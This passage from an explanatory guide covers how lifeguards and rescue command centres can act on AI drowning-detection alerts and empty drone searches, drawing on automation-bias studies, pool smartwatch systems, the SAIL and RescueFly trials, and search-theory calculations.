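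The right response to a given score also depends on the base rate. If emergencies are five times as common on days with strong rip currents, the chance of an emergency for the middle group rises from 4% to 19%, which is above the threshold for launching a boat. But if rough water also produces five times as many false alerts, the chance stays at 4%. The service needs separate false alert counts for rough and calm days before it changes its thresholds with the weather.

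The base rate is much higher in a search for one missing person than on a routine patrol. If there is a 50% chance that the person is in the area and the drone needs two hours to cover it, the rate is one emergency per four flight hours, more than ten times Fuengirola's. With the same 90% recall and one false alert per hour, about 18% of alerts would be real. The crew can therefore justify a closer look at every alert, and should probably use a lower confidence threshold than a beach patrol would.

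## Act on an alert as a lifeguard

A lifeguard who receives an alert has a few seconds to combine it with what they can see in the water. No study seems to have tested a procedure for doing this with drones, so the procedure below is a starting point for a service to try in drills.

| Situation | First seconds | Rest of the water | When the case ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, visible distress | Start the rescue and call it in | A colleague takes over the rescuer's zone | A rescuer has reached the person and checked them |
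| Alert, no visible distress | Look at the marked place for about ten seconds | Everyone else keeps scanning their own zone | Somebody has seen the person breathing and in control |
| No alert, visible distress | Start the rescue without looking at the screen | A colleague takes over the rescuer's zone | A rescuer has reached the person and checked them |
| No alert, no visible distress | Keep scanning as if there were no drone | Everyone keeps scanning their own zone | It doesn't end until the watch does |

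When the lifeguard can see what the alert reports, no further check is needed before responding. The drone will probably hover over the casualty, leaving the rest of the beach with no camera and one fewer lifeguard, so whoever takes over the zone should expect no alerts from the drone. A lifeguard working alone has to signal the other bathers out of the water on the way to the casualty.

If an alert points to a swimmer who looks fine, the lifeguard should keep watching for about ten seconds. The struggling people in Carballo-Fazanes and Bierens' videos resurfaced about every seven seconds, so a quick glance could easily catch someone in trouble while their head is up.

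If the alert's picture shows a person but nobody is visible there now, the boat should set out while the drone searches, because a swimmer who has gone under can't wait for a closer look. If the picture shows only foam or a buoy, the lifeguard can ask the pilot for a lower pass and go back to scanning the water. One person should make these checks, because an alert tends to draw the whole team's attention to the same spot.

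A lifeguard who sees someone in distress should carry out the same rescue whether or not there has been an alert. The lifeguard should log the case afterwards so that the service can count it as a miss if no alert came in time.

### When an alert may be closed

The death of the seven-year-old boy in the Whanganui pool shows how a lifeguard can misjudge a correct warning. No AI was involved. The Whanganui Chronicle reported that a member of the public alerted the lifeguard to the boy, who was floating face down. The lifeguard asked a child to touch the boy's shoulder, saw the boy's leg move and thought he was holding his breath. The lifeguard then walked over and asked a nearby adult whether the boy was all right. The adult tapped the boy, got no response and lifted him out.

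The coroner argued that an early alert from drowning detection software would let a lifeguard "respond, assess the situation and intervene if required", RNZ reports. An earlier alert might well have saved the boy. But a bather had already correctly alerted the lifeguard, who lost time assessing the report. The software would have alerted the same lifeguard, who might have made the same mistake.

Movement is therefore too weak a reason to close an alert. Water Industry Research Hub's *Assistive Lifeguard Technology* (2023) warns that casualties can move involuntarily after blacking out. A lifeguard should close an alert only after seeing one of these:

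- the person's face clear of the water and the person swimming under control for about ten seconds
- the person answering in words, or swimming a few metres when asked
- a rescuer beside the person who has checked them

A lifeguard shouldn't close an alert just because the swimmer waves, a friend is nearby or the box has vanished from the screen. If the lifeguard can't tell which swimmer the alert was about, it stays open. After closing an alert, the lifeguard should look at the same swimmer again within half a minute, because a few dismissed alerts will be real.

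### Why silence never clears a swimmer

When a lifeguard is worried about a swimmer, silence from the system is some evidence that the swimmer is fine, but weaker evidence than the lifeguard may think. If the system has recall R per incident and rarely sends false alerts, silence multiplies the odds of an emergency by about 1 − R. The table applies this to a lifeguard who initially thinks there is a 50% or a 10% chance that the swimmer is in trouble.

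| System's recall (per incident) in those conditions | Chance after silence, starting from 50% | Chance after silence, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 8% |
| 70% | 23% | 3% |
| 90% | 9% | 1% |

In the earlier example, a 10% chance justified launching a boat and a 3% chance justified sending the drone down. With 90% recall, the absence of an alert would lower the estimate for the first swimmer to just below the 10% needed for a launch, which is the best argument for treating that absence as evidence.

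The argument fails because recall increases with time. In the earlier example, a system that waits for ten seconds of unbroken agreement took 19 seconds on average to send an alert. If a lifeguard notices a struggle after five seconds, that system can't have sent an alert yet. The swimmer may also be outside the camera's view or in glare, where the system rarely works, and the lifeguard on the tower usually can't tell.

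Lifeguards can't learn from experience how far to trust the absence of an alert, either. At Fuengirola's rate of one emergency per 43 flight hours, a system with 90% recall would miss one about every 430 flight hours. A system that found only half of the emergencies would miss one about every 86 flight hours, so it too would seem reliable for weeks at a time.

A rule against treating the absence of an alert as a sign that a swimmer is safe discards a little information. But it's simple enough to follow under pressure, and it still works on days when the software fails.

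### Acting on alerts and relaxing without them

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or lack of output, over other evidence. A lifeguard may swim out to the wrong person because of an alert, or stop looking carefully because there hasn't been one. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler call acting on alerts "compliance" and holding back when there are none "reliance" in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*.

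Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier experiments and found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. This happened to experts as well as beginners, and practice alone didn't eliminate it. Lifeguards are in that position for much of the day, answering questions while they watch a rip current and listen to the radio.

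*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports an experiment with 32 students that measured how false alerts and missed failures damage trust. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was hard to read. In 40 of the 80 scored trials, the gauge went out of its safe range and the student had to press a key. One group had no help. The second had a spoken alert that was always right, the third had one that caught all 40 of these failures but also gave 32 false alerts, and the fourth had one that gave no false alerts but missed 32 of the failures.

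False alerts did more harm than misses. Students whose aid also gave false alerts took 1.69 seconds to respond to a correct one, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect aid. Students with no aid took 0.91 seconds on the same trials, so the aid with false alerts made people slower than having no aid, even though it caught every failure. Misses didn't have this effect, as students with the miss-prone aid responded to its few alerts in 0.37 seconds.

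Both kinds of error made students less willing to rely on the aid's silence, so they kept checking the gauge when there was no alert and steered less accurately. The average steering error was 243 with the false-alert-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone one, a difference that could be due to chance. The other two groups scored between 98 and 131. False alerts therefore reduced trust in both the aid's alerts and its silence, while misses reduced trust only in its silence.

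Some of that damage is useful for a lifeguard, whose main job is watching the water. The students lost points at steering because they no longer trusted the aid when it gave no alert. But when the miss-prone aid missed a failure, students caught it themselves 95% of the time. A lifeguard should likewise keep checking the water when the drone gives no alert. Responding slowly to correct alerts has no such benefit.

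The sizes of these effects won't carry over to a beach. The researchers had told the students which error to expect, and there was a failure in 44% of the cases where the miss-prone aid gave no alert, so the students had frequent reason to check. Beach lifeguards would see misses too rarely to stay suspicious. They would also see many more false alerts. Even the false-alert-prone aid's alerts were correct 56% of the time, compared with about 2% in the Fuengirola example. Both differences suggest lifeguards would relax more and respond more slowly than the students did.

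Pool lifeguards report some of the same effects. In a 2019 survey, ukactive heard from 540 lifeguards who had worked with drowning detection systems. Of these, 64% agreed that there were too many false alarms, 40% that they could respond faster with the system, and 17% that they concentrated less. The 17% is probably too low, because lifeguards may not notice that they are concentrating less or may not want to admit it. One lifeguard realised how much the team relied on the system only when it broke for two weeks and each shift needed extra staff.

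The 70 lifeguards whose system had alerted them to a drowning casualty were more likely to say they could respond quicker (53%), but also more likely to complain about false alarms (74%).

### What the pair finds together

Suppose a lifeguard finds 60% of emergencies and a system finds 70%. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%, so together they find 88%. If the lifeguard relaxes and finds only 40%, that chance rises to 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%, and together they find 82%. This is still much better than the 60% the lifeguard finds alone, but with a weaker system the gain would almost disappear.

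| System's recall (per incident) | With a lifeguard who still finds 60% | With a lifeguard who relaxes to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 88% | 82% |
| 35% | 74% | 61% |
| 0% (drone on the ground) | 60% | 40% |

If the lifeguard relaxes this much, a system that finds less than a third of emergencies would leave this beach worse off than no system. In general, if the lifeguard's own recall falls from h to r, the system has to find at least (h − r) ÷ (1 − r) of emergencies to make up the loss. Here that is 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or 33%. The bottom row shows why battery changes are dangerous for a team that has got used to the drone.

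The 88% is optimistic because misses are rarely independent. Glare, crowds and swimmers who sink without a struggle make emergencies harder for both people and software to spot. Suppose half of the emergencies are easy to spot and half are hard. The lifeguard finds 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, while the system finds 95% and 45%. Their averages are still 60% and 70%, but together they find 99.5% of the easy cases and only 61.5% of the hard ones, or about 81% overall.

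The lifeguard also has to accept the system's correct alerts. Together, the lifeguard and the system find 88 of every 100 emergencies, including 28 that only the system detects. If the lifeguard wrongly dismisses one in ten of those 28, the total falls to about 85.

A supplier can report the 70% and a service can measure the 60%, but neither figure shows how well people and software perform together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from various fields that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences in standard deviations to make different tasks comparable. On average, people and AI together scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone.

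The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the pair beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people alone recognised birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

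This matters most when a lifeguard is deciding whether to overrule the software and close an alert. With a few swimmers in calm water, an experienced lifeguard is probably the better judge. In a large crowd, the lifeguard should ask for a closer look before closing the alert, even if the marked swimmer seems fine, because experienced lifeguards missed most of the drownings in Sharpe and colleagues' animated pool when it held a large crowd.

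The meta-analysis is weaker evidence that lifeguards shouldn't use alerts at all. In most of its experiments, the person and the AI judged the same case and the person made the final decision. A beach alert can instead point to a swimmer the lifeguard hasn't looked at, and most of the gain in the calculation comes from alerts like that. The experiments also predate mid-2023, and AI has improved a great deal since.

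There seem to be no comparable experiments with lifeguards and live alerts from 2025 or 2026. Emergencies are rare, so ordinary use provides evidence slowly. The OECD incident-database entry *AI System Supports Lifeguards in German Swimming Pools to Prevent Drowning* (2026) notes that the German pools it covers had not yet reported or prevented a real emergency by June.

### Does checking every alert draw eyes off the water?

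Some lifeguards object that frequent alerts make them worse at their job. Suppose a lifeguard spends three seconds reading each alert and ten seconds watching one swimmer. One alert an hour would take up 0.4% of the lifeguard's time, 20 would take up 7%, and 100 would take up 36%, which is more than any team could spare.

At the low rate, spending those 13 seconds on an alert is clearly worthwhile. At Fuengirola's base rate, the chance that another emergency starts in that time is about 1 in 12,000, while the chance that the alert is real is about 2%, some 240 times higher. The lifeguard is also still looking at the water for ten of the 13 seconds.

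The objection is stronger when people must watch a screen as well as respond to alerts. Pool lifeguards told ukactive that nobody can look at eight screens within a ten-second scan. Some teams had split the ten seconds evenly between the water and the screens, which halves the time spent looking at the water whether or not there is an alert.

False alerts can also distract people between alerts. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked pilots' eyes while an aid monitored the aircraft's systems. Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms drew the pilots' gaze towards the gauges the alarm was based on and away from their other tasks. A beach lifeguard might similarly start checking the tablet to see what the software is about to flag.

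A service should therefore keep checking every alert but limit how many the lifeguard gets. If there are more than a few an hour, someone away from the water should check them first and pass on those that need a second look. The lifeguard on the tower shouldn't have to watch a screen.

### What a good alert shows

A lifeguard first needs to know where to look, so the alert should give the location in terms the team already uses, such as "80 metres out, left of the red buoy". A dot on a map takes longer because the lifeguard has to match the map to the water. The position should also update, because a swimmer drifting at half a metre a second moves about eight metres if the lifeguard takes 15 seconds to read the alert and find the spot.

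The picture is mainly for identifying the swimmer. Swimwear and the people nearby make it easier to pick somebody out from a tower, so the picture should be wide enough to show both. From 50 metres up, with the wide-angle camera used in the earlier examples, a patch of sea 10 metres across is about 430 pixels wide in the full-size frame. If the software shrinks the frame to 640 pixels before cropping, the patch is only about 70 pixels wide and the swimmer is a blur. A few seconds of video are better than a still, because a still may show a struggling person at a moment when their head is up.

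Suppliers sometimes offer the confidence score to help people judge an alert. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing the AI's confidence or explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. Two labels tied to actions, such as "look" and "look and get the boat ready", would be easier to use than a score, provided the service sets them from its own drills and shadow-mode results.

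A watch suits the lifeguard on the tower because it can vibrate while they watch the water, and its small screen gives them little reason to keep looking at it. A tablet shows a better picture, but it has to be held and is hard to read in sunlight, so it is better for the pilot or the person who checks alerts. Lynxight's *Smartwatch alerts poolside* describes a watch that vibrates and shows a snapshot and the exact location. If nobody acknowledges the alert, it goes to a poolside workstation and then to the duty manager. A beach would need the same backup, because a lifeguard in the surf may not feel a vibration through a wetsuit.

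Acknowledging an alert and closing it should be separate actions, so that a lifeguard who taps the watch to stop the buzzing doesn't also close the alert. Lifeguards should be able to silence repeated alerts about a fixed object for a while, but not all alerts for a whole stretch of water. One lifeguard in ukactive's survey complained that an alert about a line on the pool floor came back several times after they cancelled it.

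The display should also show which water the camera is currently covering. According to slides hosted by NASA, the more a system does for people, the worse they cope when it fails, and showing them what the automation is doing can help. For a lifeguard, the most useful information is probably a plain warning that the drone has landed or moved on.

### Smartwatch alerts in Australian pools

Australian public pools are the largest example of this kind of alert in use. *Inside the lifesaving AI technology that has already saved two Australians* (Edwards, August 2026) reported that about 100 facilities were getting the technology. ABC News' *AI Technology Enhances Swimming Pool Lifeguard Capabilities This Summer* had put the number at 120 in December 2025. Fixed cameras watch the swimmers, and the software sends the location of anyone who may be in trouble to a lifeguard's watch. The Israeli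 company Lynxight supplies much of the technology. Pools can show how lifeguards handle alerts, but they reveal little about detection from a drone because their water is clearer and calmer than the sea.

Most of the impressive figures come from the supplier or its partners. Lynxight's *Prevention Over Detection* cites the City of Newcastle, in New South Wales, for the claim that the system makes lifeguards respond up to six times faster. But Inside Local Government's *AI technology trial to aid Wallsend pool safety* reported that figure the week workers were installing the cameras, so it cannot be a result of the council's trial.

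The 95% effectiveness figure cited earlier comes from Fluidra, whose investment arm put money into Lynxight in March 2025, according to Kurrant's *Brisbane City Council To Trial AI Drowning Detection At Two Public Pools* (2026). Royal Life Saving Australia, which has repeatedly praised the system, is also a Lynxight partner. In Britain, the lifesaving charity RLSS UK, another partner, called a six-month trial by the pool operator GLL successful. GLL refined the system during the trial, so the final version would need a new test to show how it performs. These links don't make the claims false, but a buyer shouldn't treat the claims as independent support for each other.

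Lynxight's *How many alerts a day should an AI pool system send* gives a more useful figure, an average of two or three alerts per pool per day, which is few enough for lifeguards to check every one. At that rate, 120 pools would produce about 300 alerts a day, or some 9,000 a month. The news reports credit the technology with saving two lives in total. Many of the other alerts may have helped tired or struggling swimmers, but the average doesn't show how many were false. It also doesn't show how many emergencies the system missed, and missed emergencies would lower the number of alerts.

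Suppliers and operators also differ about what the system is for. Royal Life Saving Australia's RJ Houston told Edwards that it was an extra layer of support and would not reduce staffing. Lynxight's *Smartwatch Alerts for Lifeguards* forecasts that staffing will fall by up to 20% in some locations, and claims that lifeguards in testing found less than half of what the system did. If a pool removes lifeguards because of the system, it loses some human detection even if the remaining lifeguards don't relax. Tommy Hughes of BlueFit, which runs more than 50 pools with the software, is more cautious. In Lynxight's *Will AI make lifeguards stop watching the water*, he says it "doesn't remove the risk and does come with limitations".

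Pool operators could answer much of this with records they probably already hold. City of Wanneroo's *Cutting edge technology keeps Wanneroo swimmers safe* (2026) covers a year of smartwatch alerts at four pools in Western Australia, during which the centre had 421,986 visitors. The statement praises the system but gives no count of alerts, false alerts or misses. If Lynxight's average applies there, the log contains roughly 3,000 to 4,400 alerts.

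Training is a cheaper way to address the risk of over-reliance. Splash's *Free online AI training helps lifeguards keep swimmers safer* (2025) describes a free Australian course on using these alerts. A course can teach the four-case procedure, but it's less likely to stop lifeguards becoming less vigilant, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't prevent automation bias.

Brisbane's trial at two pools is meant to assess detection accuracy and response times, according to Kurrant. It would be more valuable if it also tested whether lifeguards become less vigilant when they have the system. The council could run drills with actors playing casualties before the system goes live, and again once lifeguards are used to it, with alerts about the actors withheld. If lifeguards found a smaller share of the actors in the second set of drills, that would be a sign that they had started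 to rely on the system. The trial would need about 95 drills in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40%.

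## Use alerts and empty searches in a command centre

Operators in a command centre have only calls, alerts and video, sometimes from a beach hundreds of kilometres away, whereas a lifeguard who doubts an alert can look at the water. Operators also have to decide what to do when a drone has searched an area and found nobody.

### From an alert to a crew in New South Wales

One of the best-documented workflows is Surveillance AI for Lifesaving (SAIL), a Surf Life Saving NSW trial that uses fixed cameras, not drones. The cameras overlook two dangerous rock-fishing spots, Kiama Blowhole on the South Coast and Little Bay in Sydney. When the software identifies an emergency with high confidence, it alerts the State Operations Centre, where an operator checks the alert, takes control of the cameras and sends the most suitable crew. The options include jet skis, inflatable boats, drones and helicopters,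 according to Inside Local Government.

The software works largely by counting people. Steven Pearce, the organisation's chief executive, explains in James and Fuller's *AI tech takes on one of NSW's deadliest rock fishing spots* (2025) that if ten people are standing on the rocks and the count drops to nine, the software raises the alarm for a person in the water. This is easier than recognising distress, because almost anyone who falls off a rock platform in a swell needs help. But the count can also drop when somebody steps behind a boulder.

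Surf Life Saving NSW reported in November 2025 that a jet ski had picked up two fishermen at Malabar, near Little Bay, after the cameras identified them falling in. The first emergency at Kiama came in January. A large wave knocked two men into the water and the cameras identified both, Chandler (2026) reports in the ABC article *Solid start to AI camera trial with rock fisher rescue*. One man climbed out, and the other, aged 29, stayed afloat in his life jacket until a helicopter winched him ashore with minor injuries. The operation took 45 minutes.

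Pearce told Chandler that the rescue showed the project was a success. It does show that the chain from camera to crew can work, though the life jacket may have mattered more than the alert. The report doesn't give the delay between the fall and the alert, or mention whether anybody also phoned for help, so it's unclear how much time the software saved.

By August 2026, the programme was claiming "multiple rescues initiated or accelerated by AI detections", according to AFAC's *Surveillance Artificial Intelligence for Lifesaving (SAIL)* (2026), a conference abstract. An alert that initiates a rescue may save someone who would otherwise have died, but one that accelerates a rescue may bring help only a few seconds sooner.

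The 14-month trial was due to end in November 2026. Surf Life Saving NSW doesn't seem to have published final results or counts of false alerts or misses. Pearce told Chandler that the system has to cope with sun glare and distinguish people from seagulls and boats, so false alerts are a concern. Even one false alert a day at each site would have given operators about 850 to check over the trial.

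Misses will be harder to count because real falls are rare. The trial can include staged falls, and lifesavers have jumped off the rocks to train the software. But James and Fuller report that the lifesavers jumped in calm conditions, whereas the Malabar fishermen fell in during a heavy swell. A good final report would compare the alerts with every fall the centre learned about some other way, such as from an emergency call.

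### Drones that wait for an emergency call

In RescueFly, a German research project that ended in March 2024, the drone looked for a casualty only after somebody had reported an emergency. The project tested this in Lusatia, where flooded opencast mines have become large bathing lakes, many of them without lifeguards. In 2025, 393 people drowned in Germany, 85% of them in inland waters, according to BTU Cottbus-Senftenberg's *Unmanned aerial systems to improve safety around the Lausitz lakes*.

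BTU Cottbus-Senftenberg's *Research project "RescueFly" successfully tested* describes a demonstration in which the control centre responds to a call by sending the drone at the same time as the usual crews. The drone leaves a hangar on the shore and flies a precalculated route at up to 85 kilometres an hour. Its software searches for the person, and the drone can drop up to two floats. It then hovers over the person to guide the crew. A remote pilot monitors the whole flight and can intervene.

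Waiting for a call avoids most of the false alert problem, because somebody already believes there is an emergency. But the drone then can't help a swimmer nobody has noticed.

*RescueFly*, by von Beesten, Braßel and colleagues (2024), reports that the control centres were willing to decide when to send a drone but said they had neither the staff nor the expertise to fly one. They wanted a separate drone centre to supply the pilots, ideally for at least a whole German state. The study also suggests that live video could help a control centre call in more crews or recall those already on their way. Recalling crews is riskier, because the drone may have missed somebody in water that looks empty.

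There isn't enough evidence to trust RescueFly's software with that decision. Von Beesten and colleagues found that it detected people well from 30 to 50 metres up but got worse quickly at greater heights, and its training included no real swimmers in distress. *Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems for Enhanced Search and Rescue of Drowning Swimmers* (Zell, Schneidereit and colleagues, 2026) reports average precision above 99% for later versions, but the test images seem to come from the same two days of filming as the training images. The software also sorts people into "probably OK" and "probably not OK" mainly by posture. It labels divers and people floating face down "probably not OK", and people who are standing, swimming or floating "probably OK". It has no separate category for somebody struggling upright.

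Zell and colleagues also simulated response times and found that two drones in two hangars cut them to a fifth. A drone search counts as successful as soon as the person enters the camera's view, and the average leaves out searches in which that never happens. The simulation also favours the boat in one respect, because its crew knows exactly where to go. The result shows how soon a drone could get a casualty into view, but a control centre also needs to know how often the drone would find nobody.

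### How much an empty search tells you

Probability of detection is the chance that a search of an area finds a person who is there. It applies to the whole search, so a supplier's per-frame recall can't replace it.

It depends on the sweep width, which is the width of the strip the drone effectively clears on each pass. If the camera covers a strip 90 metres wide and the system finds 80% of the people in it, the sweep width is 0.8 × 90, or 72 metres. A drone that found everybody in a 72-metre strip and nobody outside it would find the same number of people on average.

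Coverage, C, compares the water effectively cleared with the size of the area:

C = sweep width × distance flown ÷ area.

Suppose the drone flies 22.4 kilometres over one square kilometre of sea. Coverage is 0.072 × 22.4 ÷ 1, or about 1.6. The standard formula, which Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the Second World War, then gives the probability of detection:

P = 1 − e^(−C).

With coverage of 1.6, this is 80%. At 10 metres a second the flight takes 37 minutes, so many drones would need a battery change partway through.

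The formula comes from dividing the flight into n short pieces, each with a chance C/n of finding the person. The chance of missing the person in all of them is (1 − C/n)^n, which approaches e^(−C) as the pieces get shorter. Extra flying therefore adds less and less to the chance of finding the person, which is 63% at a coverage of 1, 86% at 2 and 95% at 3.

The formula assumes that:

- the person stays in the area throughout the search
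- the flight is spread over the area at random, so it covers some water several times and some not at all
- each piece of the flight is an independent chance to find the person
- the sweep width is right for this person in these conditions

A drone flying parallel tracks can do better than a random search. If it makes one pass over each 90-metre strip, coverage is 0.8. The random-search formula then gives a 55% chance of detection, but the drone looks at every patch of water once, with an 80% chance of success. For a drifting person, the true figure is probably between 55% and 80%.

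The last two assumptions, by contrast, tend to make the calculated chance of finding the person too high. A swimmer in a dark wetsuit may be hard to see on every pass, so the passes aren't independent chances. Glare can also narrow the sweep width. If it falls from 72 metres to 23, the same flight's chance of finding the person drops from 80% to 40%.

### Update the map after finding nobody

Suppose the command centre divides the search area into three sectors and thinks there is a 60% chance that the missing person is in sector A. The drone searches A and finds nobody. If p is the chance before the search and d is the probability of detection, the new chance is

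p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d).

The numerator is the chance that the person is in A and the drone missed them. The denominator is the chance of finding nobody for any reason. With 80% detection, the chance that the person is in A despite the empty search is 0.12 ÷ 0.52, or 23%. With 40% detection, it is 0.36 ÷ 0.76, or 47%.

| Sector | Before the search | After an empty search of A, 80% detection | After an empty search of A, 40% detection |
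|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 23% | 47% |
| B | 25% | 48% | 33% |
| C | 15% | 29% | 20% |

An operator who believes the 80% figure would send the drone to B next, since B now looks twice as likely as A to contain the person. If the detection rate is really 40%, A is still the best place to look, because a second search there would have a 19% chance of finding the person, compared with 13% in B. Crews therefore leave an area too soon when the stated detection rate is too high, even if they do the arithmetic correctly.

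A swimmer who sinks can cause an error of this size. Suppose the system finds 80% of people at the surface but nobody under water, and the missing person is equally likely to be at the surface or below it. The overall probability of detection is then 40%. After an empty search, the chance that the person is in A is 8% at the surface and 39% under water. The centre should send divers or sonar to A instead of repeating the flight.

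People searching from the air can miss submerged targets even more often. The helicopter crew in Robbins and colleagues' experiment sighted 17% of the model sharks. At that detection rate, an empty search would lower the chance for sector A only from 60% to 55%.

A service can measure its own probability of detection by putting floating manikins in a sector and flying its normal search. Any manikin the operator wrongly dismisses counts as a miss. If the team finds 16 of 20 manikins, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 58% and 92%. After an empty search, the chance that the person is in sector A would then be anywhere from 39% at the lower rate to 11% at the higher one. Using the lower detection rate is safer when deciding whether to leave a sector.

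Repeating the search helps most if something changes, so the crew can fly in the other direction, go lower or switch to a thermal camera. Two independent searches that each had an 80% chance of detecting the person, and found nothing, would lower the chance that the person is in area A to 6%. But if the first search failed because of glare that is still there, the second adds almost nothing and the chance stays near 23%.

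### Searching for somebody who is drifting

An empty search also goes out of date, because the person may drift into water the drone has already checked. *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling* (Angelis and Boukas, 2026) combines the update with a forecast of drift for people who have fallen overboard.

The model assumes that the person drifts with the current and is also pushed downwind at about 2% of the wind's speed. With a wind of 10 metres a second and a current of 1 metre a second, a person could drift more than a kilometre in 20 minutes. The model draws an ellipse around the person's likely positions, which grows as the forecast becomes less certain. Each time the drone checks a patch and finds nobody, the model lowers the probability that the person is there, then lets it rise again because the person could drift into the patch later.

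Angelis and Boukas compared five search patterns in about a million simulations, with the drone starting 5 to 20 minutes after the fall. The table shows three of the patterns, with detectors that had a 30% or 100% chance of finding a person in a frame.

| Search pattern | People found, 30% detector | People found, 100% detector | Time to find half of them, 30% detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely places first, with planned routes | 80% | 83% | 230 seconds |
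| Spiral outwards from the centre | 77% | 85% | 267 seconds |
| Back and forth from the edge | 49% | 56% | 695 seconds |

A command centre can benefit from starting a search where the person is most likely to be. A simple spiral search gave most of the benefit, and in the strongest winds it found 70% of people, compared with 65% for the more complicated method.

A supplier could misuse the first row to argue that a weak detector is nearly as good as a perfect one. From 60 metres up, the simulated drone takes about 2.5 seconds to pass over a person and records 30 frames a second, so the person appears in about 75 frames. If the detector has a separate 30% chance of spotting the person in each frame, it will almost never miss them. In real use, misses cluster, so a 30% detector would do worse. The simulation also had no false alerts to slow the drone down.

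The forecast may also understate the uncertainty. Angelis and Boukas draw a new wind and current at each step, so many of the errors cancel out. In a real search, a reading of the current could stay wrong by a quarter of a metre a second, which would put the centre of the ellipse 300 metres off after 20 minutes. Their abstract gives a success rate above 80% even for a drone that starts 20 minutes after the fall, but the averages in the table include shorter delays, so the rate for a 20-minute delay alone is probably lower.

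### Decide who may send a crew and who may stand it down

It should be easier to send a crew than to stand one down. An operator who sees a person in trouble on the video should be able to send the nearest boat without asking a supervisor. Only the person in charge of the incident, who at sea is usually a coordinator at the national rescue centre, should be able to stand the crew down. The drone pilot can report that the search found nobody, but that report shouldn't end the response.

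Existing projects also keep people in control. ADELE, a German project that wasn't specific to water, automated almost every step between an emergency call and the drone's launch. DLR's *KoPa 45 ADELE Schlussbericht* explains that the control centre could still interrupt, change or end the flight, and that the partners deliberately left out fully autonomous operation. On shark patrols in New South Wales, the drone operator consults the lifesavers on the beach and the State Operations Centre about what to do next, according to Surf Life Saving NSW's *25000 flights mark first month of enhanced drone shark program*.

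A coordinator can reasonably stand a crew down in any of these cases:

- a rescuer has reached the person and checked them
- somebody has identified what caused the alert, such as a seal or a buoy, and nobody is missing
- the person has turned up safe, and someone has confirmed their identity

The coordinator should also account for every casualty. At Kiama the cameras detected two men in the water, and one climbed out. A coordinator told only that "the fisherman is out" might have recalled the helicopter while the other man was still in the sea.

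An empty search alone is rarely a good enough reason to stop searching a sector. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of a real emergency justified launching a boat. After one empty search with 80% detection, the chance that the person is in sector A is still 23%. Getting it below 10% takes two independent empty searches at 80% detection, or six at 40%.

Even then, the person may be in another sector. If a witness saw somebody go under and nobody saw them come out, an empty search of one sector only shifts the probability to the others. The total probability that the person is in the water can fall only if there is some chance that they got out. The coordinator may therefore learn more from calling the missing swimmer's home than from another flight.

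A coordinator may have to suspend a search without finding anybody. That decision should also depend on how long the person could survive and on the risk to the crews.

### Rank an alert against an emergency call

By default, an emergency call should take priority over an AI alert. The caller has usually seen somebody in trouble, whereas only about 2% of alerts were real in the Fuengirola example. Calls can be wrong too, and von Beesten and colleagues list false alarms among the burdens on German control centres. But an operator can ask a caller what happened, how many people are in the water and where they were last seen.

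| What the centre has | What to do first |
|---|---|
| A call about a person in trouble | Send a crew and the drone |
| An alert, and the video shows a person in trouble | Treat it like a call |
| An alert, and the person has disappeared | Send a crew while the drone searches |
| An alert, and the person looks fine | Keep watching, and ask the lifeguard on the beach to look |
| An alert, and the video shows only foam or a bird | Close it and log the reason |

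An alert and a call about the same place are much stronger evidence together than either is alone. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a call is about a real emergency. The system sends an alert within five minutes in 90% of real emergencies, and it sends one false alert an hour. The chance of a false alert in those five minutes is about 8%, so an alert raises the chance of a real emergency from 50% to about 92%. This calculation doesn't hold if the caller was watching the same drone video, because both reports could then come from the same mistake. The operator should check that the positions match before merging the reports, in case there are two casualties.

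The absence of an alert should never lower the priority of a call, because callers often report a swimmer who has already gone under.

If two incidents need the same boat, the operator should send it where it would add most to the expected chance of survival. Suppose a call has a 50% chance of being real, but a lifeguard is already swimming out, so the boat would raise the casualty's chance of survival by only 10 percentage points. An alert has a 16% chance of being real, but nobody else is near, so the boat would add 50 points. The expected gain is 0.5 × 10 = 5 points for the call and 0.16 × 50 = 8 points for the alert, so the boat should go to the alert, even though the call is about three times as likely to be real.

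### What the operator should record

Another operator should be able to take over the search from the log. For each search, it should include:

- when and where somebody last saw the person, and who reported it
- the sector's boundaries and the times the search began and ended
- the route the drone actually flied, with its height, speed and camera
- glare, waves, light and any time when the video was down
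- the software version and the confidence threshold
- the probability of detection, separately for the surface and under water, and where each figure came from
- every alert, who closed it and why
- every decision to move a crew or stand it down, and who made it

The probability of detection is the easiest of these to get wrong. An operator who writes "sector A clear" leaves out the chance of a miss and the conditions that affected it. If the operator writes "Sector A searched, nobody found, 40% detection", the next shift can see that A may still be the best place to look.

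If drill results show that a detection figure was too high, the coordinator can recalculate the map from the log. The service can also use the log to check its estimates after the person has been found. If casualties are repeatedly found in sectors that the drone had supposedly searched with 80% detection, the real figure is probably lower.

### What the EU AI Act requires

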